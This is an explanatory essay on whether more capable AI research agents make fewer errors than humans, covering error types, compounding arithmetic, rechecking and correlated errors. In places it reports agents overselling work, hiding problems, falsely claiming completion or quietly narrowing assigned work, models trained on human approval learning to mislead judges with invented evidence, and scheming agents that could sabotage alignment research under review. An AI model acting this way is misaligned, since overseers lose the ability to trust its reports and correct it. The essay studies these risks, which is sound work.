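# Whether more capable AI systems make fewer errors than humans in research

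## What counts as an error in research, and what is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of scientific research, including searching the literature, writing code, running experiments, analysing data and drafting papers. Each generation can take on harder work than the one before. Greater capability does not automatically mean fewer mistakes, though some people expect AI systems to make fewer as they improve, eventually fewer than human researchers, and to need less checking as a result. Capability means how hard a task a system can complete, and researchers measure it with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) or by the length of task the system can finish. The error rate is the share of steps, claims or papers that contain a mistake, so a system could finish a harder project than its predecessor and leave more mistakes in it.

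The question became practical in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. The company also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

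The use of AI in research has spread well beyond the AI companies. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day, and found substantial demand for ways to verify its output. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), from the developer Anthropic, drew on 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. At Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of off-the-shelf AI agents a scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and proofs that the two researchers expected to need months to review. How much of such output a person has to read depends on how often it is wrong, and in what way. Errors would matter even more under proposals to eventually give AI agents the main responsibility for AI safety research.

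### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI model that can run code, use tools and work through many steps of a research task without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. The model then uses that output to choose the next action, and the process repeats until the agent submits a final result or uses up its budget.

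Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, define an agent as a model together with its scaffold (which they call a "harness"). This definition is sensible because either part can cause a failure. A program may crash because the scaffold mishandles files, while a bad inference from good data usually comes from the model. An error rate therefore describes the pair, and it may change when the same model is used with a different scaffold.

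Fei and colleagues divide an agent's project into six stages: planning, retrieving the literature, carrying out the work, analysing the results, writing up, and reviewing its own report. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, agents completed large literature reviews, repaired the software environments for their experiments, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, obtained outside reviews through the web and by email, and typeset finished papers. People helped with logistics, such as supplying login credentials, fixing a fault in the scaffold or extending a deadline.

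Most scientists give AI a smaller part than this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI proposes a scale for how much of the work AI does. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 2, a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A person therefore has a good chance of seeing a mistake in an intermediate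 step at level 2 and a much smaller chance at level 4, even if the model makes the mistake equally often.

### Four kinds of error

Research can go wrong in its execution, its method, its interpretation or its reporting.

An execution error occurs when the work does not do what the researcher intended. Suppose an analyst merges the records of two hospitals by patient number, but both hospitals number their patients from one. The merged file combines one person's blood pressure with another's diagnosis. The code runs without an error message, and every later calculation uses the mismatched records. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover published findings, lists similar cases under "unsound implementation", including missing data normalisation and bugs that corrupt the results.

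In a method error, the code does what the researcher intended, but the study's design cannot answer the question. The standard example in machine learning is leakage of test data into training. If scans from the same patient are in both the training and test data of a diagnostic program, the program can score well by recognising patients, so its score is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

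An interpretation error occurs when the work is sound but the author draws a conclusion that the results do not support. For example, suppose a small drug trial finds no statistically significant difference between the treated and untreated groups, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference as large as the one observed. The author would be wrong to conclude that the drug has no effect. Small trials miss many real effects, so this one did not settle whether the drug works.

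A reporting error is a mismatch between a paper and the work behind it. For example, a table might give an accuracy of 91% for an experiment that nobody ran, or the methods section might describe a procedure that the code never implements. These are integrity failures, and they differ from overclaiming, in which the author states a conclusion more strongly than the results support. Fei and colleagues make the same distinction, and they regard reporting work that the agent did not do as more serious than drawing too strong a conclusion from an experiment that took place.

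The four kinds of error call for different checks. A careful reader can catch the misread drug trial from the paper alone. The invented accuracy figure may look ordinary on the page, and a reviewer has to open the logs to discover that no run produced it. Fei and colleagues sort agents' failures into 45 patterns, but comparing agents with people requires categories that apply equally well to both, as the four broad kinds do.

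Some failures on such lists are not errors in this sense. *FIRE-Bench* includes agents that never stop running experiments and agents that quit after writing the scripts. These agents visibly fail to deliver, so nobody comes to believe anything false. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a harder case, in which agents replace their assigned work with fewer experiments or an easier comparison, without permission. Human researchers narrow their projects all the time, often for good reasons. If the resulting paper states the narrower scope plainly, its claims may all be true even though the assignment remains unfulfilled, but presenting the reduced work as the whole is a reporting error.

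### Units, severity and review

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of agents at work, gives two counts for the same 124 runs by a Claude model. The first is 310 steps at which the software detected an explicit failure, such as a tool returning an error message. The second adds places where the model's own text contained phrases like "let me correct", which brings the total to 462. Neither count gives the number of mistakes left in the final output. When an agent notices and fixes a mistake, the larger count rises even though the result improves. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the passage within a run as its unit and looks for the place where the reasoning went wrong, which a grade for the final answer cannot show.

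Counting errors per paper instead of per step can reverse a comparison. Suppose a human researcher makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps and needs 50 steps for a paper, while an agent makes one in 0.5% of steps and needs 200. If mistakes are independent, the chance that a paper contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate per step and *n* is the number of steps. That chance is about 40% for the human's paper and 63% for the agent's, even though the agent's error rate per step is half the human's. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but small error rates do add up over long projects.

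A simple count also gives a misnumbered reference the same weight as a leaked test set. For most purposes, the rate of severe errors, those large enough to change or invalidate a main result, matters more than the total. A system that eliminated nearly all typos and coding bugs but chose the wrong control group as often as before would have a much lower error rate, but its conclusions might be hardly more trustworthy.

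The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted before or after review. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer, human or AI, catches before anyone relies on the work. The errors that remain are undetected errors. Suppose a human draft contains 10 errors per 100 claims and reviewers catch 70% of them, leaving 3. If an agent's draft contains only 6, but reviewers catch just 40% because the errors are less familiar or better hidden, 3.6 remain, more than in the human draft. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about undetected errors in research that has already been through human review.

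Peer review works differently for papers written by humans and papers written by AI agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that journals and conferences rely on authors to check their work before submitting it and to take responsibility for it, so reviewers only have to take a second look. When a person submits an agent's paper without reading it, that first check has not been done.

### Which human, and which task

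"Fewer errors than humans" can mean fewer than an average researcher in the field, fewer than a leading expert, or fewer than the published paper contains. A system may well make fewer errors than the average researcher but more than the expert, so two people who disagree about whether AI is "better than humans" can both be right.

Published papers are a demanding and slightly unfair comparison for an agent's output, which is often a first complete draft. Human researchers have usually revised a published paper several times, received comments from colleagues and referees, and left their failed attempts unpublished. Treating published work as the correct answer also assumes that it is right. *FIRE-Bench* counts it as a failure when an agent departs from the human researchers' method, for instance by omitting critical control conditions or using an alternative experimental design. Omitting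 a control is often a mistake, but an alternative design may be as good as the original. Fei and colleagues avoid this problem in 70 of their 100 tasks, which have no computable target, by judging whether the agent's process is rigorous and consistent with itself, though this makes the results depend more on the judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* presents human experts' criticisms of the agents' papers alongside the agents' self-reviews.

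A purely human baseline is also getting harder to find. The scientists whom Liao and colleagues studied asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests to ChatGPT. Papers from 2026 therefore contain an unknown mixture of human and AI mistakes. Error rates for humans working without AI have to come from older papers, or from experiments that keep AI tools away from the participants.

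The comparison also has to keep the task fixed. OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long a person would need to do them, and the researchers have been giving agents more complex tasks as the agents improve. The error rate on any given task could therefore fall while the error rate across all the agents' work stays the same. The rate on a fixed task shows whether the system has improved, and the overall rate shows how often someone relying on the work will encounter errors. The date of a measurement also matters because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira caution, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

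### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

All of this assumes that someone can recognise an error. That is easy for some research tasks. In November 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues have developed the distinction for research. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's findings imply, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well.

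Errors are hard to count on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. Few people could specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether there is a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues' historical example of a hard-to-supervise task involves the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, and a panel of the best of them would have marked a paper that assumed the aether as correct. A low measured error rate on such a task may therefore mean that the work contains few errors, or that the judges missed errors because they share the blind spot that produced them.

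Research projects mix the two sorts of task, often within a single step. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent probes another AI system for bad behaviour. Running the probes looks crisp, but somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Getting any of these choices wrong can spoil an experiment even if its code has no errors.

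Benchmarks tend to favour crisp tasks, because a program can grade them cheaply. The 2026 forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that this selection biases estimates of model capability upwards, since models are especially good at tasks on which they can measure their progress and improve step by step. Qualified people can grade the work instead. For example, the maintainers of a software project can judge whether they would accept an AI system's contribution. This is slow and expensive, and on hard-to-supervise tasks it reintroduces the judges' own errors.

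### Mistakes and deception

A model might also put false results into its research on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and such an agent could sabotage a study while appearing to do it well. The question of whether more capable systems make fewer errors is about mistakes made without any such plan. Deception needs separate treatment, partly because greater skill would no longer suggest greater accuracy, since a more skilful saboteur would hide faults better.

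In practice, errors are hard to distinguish from deliberate deception. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. This behaviour need not involve a hidden objective. It could result from training that rewards work for looking good to a grader, or from carelessness about the difference between what the model planned and what it did. A reviewer usually can't identify the cause from the output, because a fabricated number looks the same whatever led to it. A workable rule is to count what ends up in the research, regardless of motive. An unsupported figure in a results table is then a reporting error, as it would be in an audit of human papers, where honest mistakes and misconduct can also look identical.

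## The theoretical case that greater capability lowers error rates

A more capable AI system should be less likely to make a mistake at any given step of research. A model that knows more statistics should choose the wrong test less often, and one that reasons better should misread fewer results. Models' answers to factual questions offer some support for this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 states fewer plausible falsehoods than earlier models, especially when it reasons before answering, although standard training and tests still reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suspected that models already make things up less often than people do, though in more surprising ways.

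Agents also have advantages that have little to do with knowledge. They do not get tired or bored, so they should read the four-hundredth data file as carefully as the first. They can redo a whole analysis and compare the results, which human researchers seldom have time to do. They can also correct some of their own mistakes before anyone else sees the work.

### Why small gains per step matter

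Let *p* now be the chance that a single step succeeds, rather than the chance that it goes wrong. If steps are again independent and nobody corrects mistakes, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A 100-step task then fails 63% of the time at *p* = 0.99, but only 10% of the time at *p* = 0.999. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point between the two.

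Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If *p* is the model's accuracy on each step, its success rate falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps at *p* = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. A model that improves only slightly on short tests may therefore improve much more on long projects.

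Correcting errors also raises the per-step success rate in the formula. If an agent slips on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten slips, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, so the success rate rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Severe errors are also rarer when most slips are harmless. If 1% of steps contain an uncorrected slip, but nine in ten of those slips are typos that change no result, the chance of a severe error in 100 steps is about 10%, even though most of the finished papers contain a mistake.

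### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested how closely real models follow this arithmetic. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, as the optimistic argument predicts. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error when it answered without written reasoning.

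Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, so *p* was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the record was correct, so the length of the record was not their main problem. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

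Models that reason before each answer avoided the problem in this test. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. However, their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, whereas a research agent usually has to build on its earlier work.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models in a setting closer to that. Each model was shown one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told to check them before writing its own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and labelling the solutions as wrong did not remove the effect. The effect was much smaller in the strongest models, so capability seems to weaken it without removing it. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about four, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B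 fell from 52% to 18% on one set. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answer, but improved when it took a majority vote over fresh attempts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect in seven open models answering science questions, where more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

Self-conditioning makes errors cluster, but it cannot cause the first mistake, so it does not change the chance of a flawless run. Suppose 100-step projects contain one error each on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of projects are flawless. If the same errors are concentrated in a tenth of the projects, 90% are flawless and the rest have ten errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern, in which runs tend to go either well or badly off course. It treats independent compounding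 as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed.

A single error can also make every later result wrong, even if no further errors occur. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use a wrong identifier early on, then build on the faulty table as though it were correct. Every later calculation may be right for the data it uses, so the error rate per step is very low even though the conclusion is wrong.

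### How much rechecking and repair can do

The best demonstration of cheap rechecking is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

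Voting works well here because independent errors rarely coincide. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, an answer that leads by *k* votes is wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, that is about one in a million. A lead of four makes an error roughly a hundred times rarer.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew how to divide it into steps, supplied the strategy, and only needed the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. The errors were also close to independent, since no step went wrong both times in two runs over 10,000 sampled steps. Few research projects come already divided into steps like this. If most runs of a model would choose the same unsuitable control group, a vote among them will choose it too.

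Better reasoning may make such agreement among wrong answers more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, taking eight answers to each problem. Reasoning made the models much more accurate, cutting the share of problems on which they got fewer than half their answers right from 37% to 14%. But two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. When a reasoning model was wrong, a second run was therefore less likely to expose the error by disagreeing.

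Some models repair far fewer than nine slips in ten. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps in tests of multi-turn tool use. At that rate, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 rises only to about 0.992, and a 100-step task succeeds 44% of the time, compared with 90% if the model repaired nine slips in ten. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often overlook errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors are presented as someone else's work. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Giving the work to a fresh copy of the model may therefore help. Telling a model to check itself is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues tried it, some models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while others made new arithmetic errors during the check.

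Stronger models probably correct more of their mistakes, especially when they get feedback that a step has failed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The newer models still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

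Research contains both kinds of setting. A program that crashes produces an error message, whereas a badly chosen control group still produces a plausible number. If nine in ten of an agent's slips cause crashes and it fixes all of those, it reaches the nine-in-ten repair rate. But the remaining errors produce no error message, so getting better at fixing crashes would not reduce them.

### Failure rates and task length

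Real projects do not divide neatly into countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of METR's results in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human task time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

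On Ord's model, an agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. The best model METR had tested by early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, which would put its 99% level at under a minute. Task lengths were then doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would need about four more years to do at 99% reliability what they could already do at 50%.

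Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Better recovery could explain the difference, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of more and less skilled people could also explain it.

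Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had fitted curves that allowed the failure rate to change during a task, and the fitted rate fell for every AI model. If the rate does fall, agents would do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life model predicts. Newer AI models had lower failure rates overall, but the shape of the curve had hardly changed. Estimates for high reliability are especially uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

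Even the declining failure rate may be an artefact of mixing tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises during the task.

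Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop. These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research agents. Still, the results suggest that measuring *p* on short tasks and raising it to a higher power can overestimate success on longer ones.

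Steps also differ in difficulty within a project. If a project depends on 99 routine steps that each succeed with probability 0.9999, and one judgement, such as the choice of control group, that succeeds with probability 0.7, it succeeds 69% of the time. Making the routine steps perfect raises that only to 70%. Greater capability would cut the error rate substantially here if it improved the judgement, but it could improve routine steps such as coding without doing so.

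### When people assign longer tasks

A tenfold fall in the error rate per step, even if it is real and applies to every step, leaves the error rate per task about the same if people respond by assigning tasks ten times as long. At *p* = 0.999, a 1,000-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, the same as a 100-step task at *p* = 0.99. The system has still improved, because the same amount of work now contains a tenth as many errors.

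People seem to assign agents more work as the agents improve. OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents more complex work, and the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic attributed partly to users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. Running time is only a rough guide to the number of steps, though. Reliability can also lag behind capability for reasons other than longer assignments, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model development.

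A laboratory that kept assigning 100-step tasks instead of longer ones would reduce its failure rate from 63% to 10%. It could also divide a 1,000-step project into ten parts and verify each result before starting the next part, so that a mistake would mean redoing 100 steps instead of ruining the project. Zhao's experiment gives some support for this, because the model's error rate returned to the level of the short task when it restarted at step 25 with the correct intermediate value. But that value can be hard to obtain. A program can check a calculation or a formal proof at the end of each part, but it usually can't determine whether the question chosen in the first part was the right one, and a mistake there would carry through all ten.

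## The theoretical case that AI errors are harder to catch

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than people could still leave more in finished research if reviewers find its mistakes harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They grant that human research contains errors too, but claim that AI-generated alignment research could contain more than comparable human research after both have passed human review.

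They consider a plan in which AI agents would study how to align the next generation of agents, and people would use the results to estimate the chance that the new generation is scheming. If the estimate were low enough, people would deploy the new agents, which would then help assess their own successors. An undetected error could therefore lead people to deploy a dangerous system, believing it was safe.

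Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research. Agents learn to produce work that people approve of, they make unfamiliar mistakes, their errors are more correlated, they produce more than people can read, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. There is direct experimental evidence about training for approval and correlated errors, but the other three reasons rest mostly on argument.

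### Training for human approval

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which reward answers that look right. This training discourages the mistakes that raters notice but not the ones they miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls positive feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour and notes that models trained this way sometimes give answers whose correctness is hard to judge.

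This selection lowers the detection rate, but it does not by itself increase the number of undetected errors. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a paper and reviewers catch seven. If training eliminates six of those seven, reviewers catch only one of the remaining four. The detection rate falls from 70% to 25%, but three errors still go undetected. For that number to rise, training must also make wrong work more convincing.

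Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model to win human approval can make its errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. They paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the judges accepted more of their wrong outputs. In one version of the question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the common errors that people look for.

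These models were far weaker than current agents, and the judges had little time. The programming reward also depended only on whether a program passed its two simplest tests. Developers can avoid some of the problem by training agents on tasks that a program can grade thoroughly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will help on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no such grader.

### Strange mistakes, too many papers and arguments nobody can follow

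Reviewers know to check for common human mistakes, such as badly chosen control groups, but an AI agent may make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether another model is scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name, realise it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer who read only the resulting paper would not see the file name.

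Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss mistakes of this kind. Some unfamiliar mistakes could be easier to catch, because a bizarre mistake may stand out. Once reviewers know about a type of mistake, they can add it to their checklists. The argument is more persuasive for mistakes that vary too much for a checklist and leave no trace in the paper.

The volume of AI research makes errors harder to catch. If agents write ten times as many papers at the same error rate, there are ten times as many errors, and hurried reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. Combining the results also becomes harder. A safety assessment based on five papers has ten pairs of papers that might share a flaw, while one based on 500 papers has 124,750 pairs. Even a check of every pair would miss some dependencies, because they involve larger groups of papers. People could read only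 the most important papers, but if an agent chose them, people would have to trust its judgement.

Agents can produce more than people can comfortably read, as Gusev and Bernal Neira found with their backlog of drafts and proofs. The effect on the detection rate is less clear. Readers who know that some AI papers are wrong, but not which ones, can give each paper less weight. That would protect them from overconfidence, but they would learn less from the research.

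Arguments that people cannot follow are mainly a concern for future systems. Suppose an agent invents a measure of a model's internal activity and argues that the model is safe whenever the measure stays low. If the measure corresponds to no human concept, a reviewer could confirm every calculation and still not know whether the measure had anything to do with safety. Formal proofs partly solve this problem, because software can check them even if nobody understands them. But a person still has to decide whether the theorem describes what people mean by "safe".

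### Ten papers with one assumption

Agents that run on the same model may make correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together, because they share the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and any biases in the rewards that shaped it. Their papers may also share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

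Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rest on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that every paper is wrong if the assumption is false. All ten are then wrong at least 10% of the time, about a million times as often.

Auditing the papers one at a time would not reveal the difference. If each paper has an 11% chance of failing for its own reasons when the assumption is true, its overall chance of being wrong is still 20%. The chance that all ten papers are right rises from 11% to 28%. The danger comes from treating ten agreeing papers as ten separate pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an assessment can go wrong in this way even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

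Human research has the same weakness, as the long acceptance of the aether showed. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that agents add sources of correlation. How much correlation they add may depend on the model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 34 of 35 agents running Codex chose the same measure of trading volume, but only 60 of 150 Claude agents did.

### Experiments on shared mistakes

Using models from different companies would help most to catch errors if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, where most questions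 had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend by another method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. They measured how much two models agreed beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracy, and found that this similarity was greater among more capable models.

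Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored ten percentage points higher than the small model on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

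Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models would make the same errors in research. They offer only a few wrong answers, some designed to be tempting, and two good models will both be marked wrong wherever the answer key is mistaken. But shared errors still have practical consequences on these tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

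In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r* is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

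People share errors too. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison probably favors people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer. Human reviewers of research also miss some of the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

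Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together were no more accurate than one agent working alone. Models from different companies may not be much more independent when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some correlation is unavoidable when every forecaster misses the same surprising events.

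Coding projects are closer to what research agents do. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests from real software projects, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. On 16% of the chains (about 45), all ten agents failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail together on fewer than one chain. Some chains were harder than others, so this does not show that the agents made the same mistakes.

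The share of questions that every model gets wrong also depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 5.2% of questions on a mathematics test were answered incorrectly by every model, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that answered them. Even when some model is right, someone still has to identify which one.

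### Whether models can check one another

Models whose errors are only partly correlated can still catch one another's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with models judging their own solutions and those of other models. Discarding the solutions a checker rejected improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own work. Stronger models improved their own results less than weaker models did, but improved the results of other families more.

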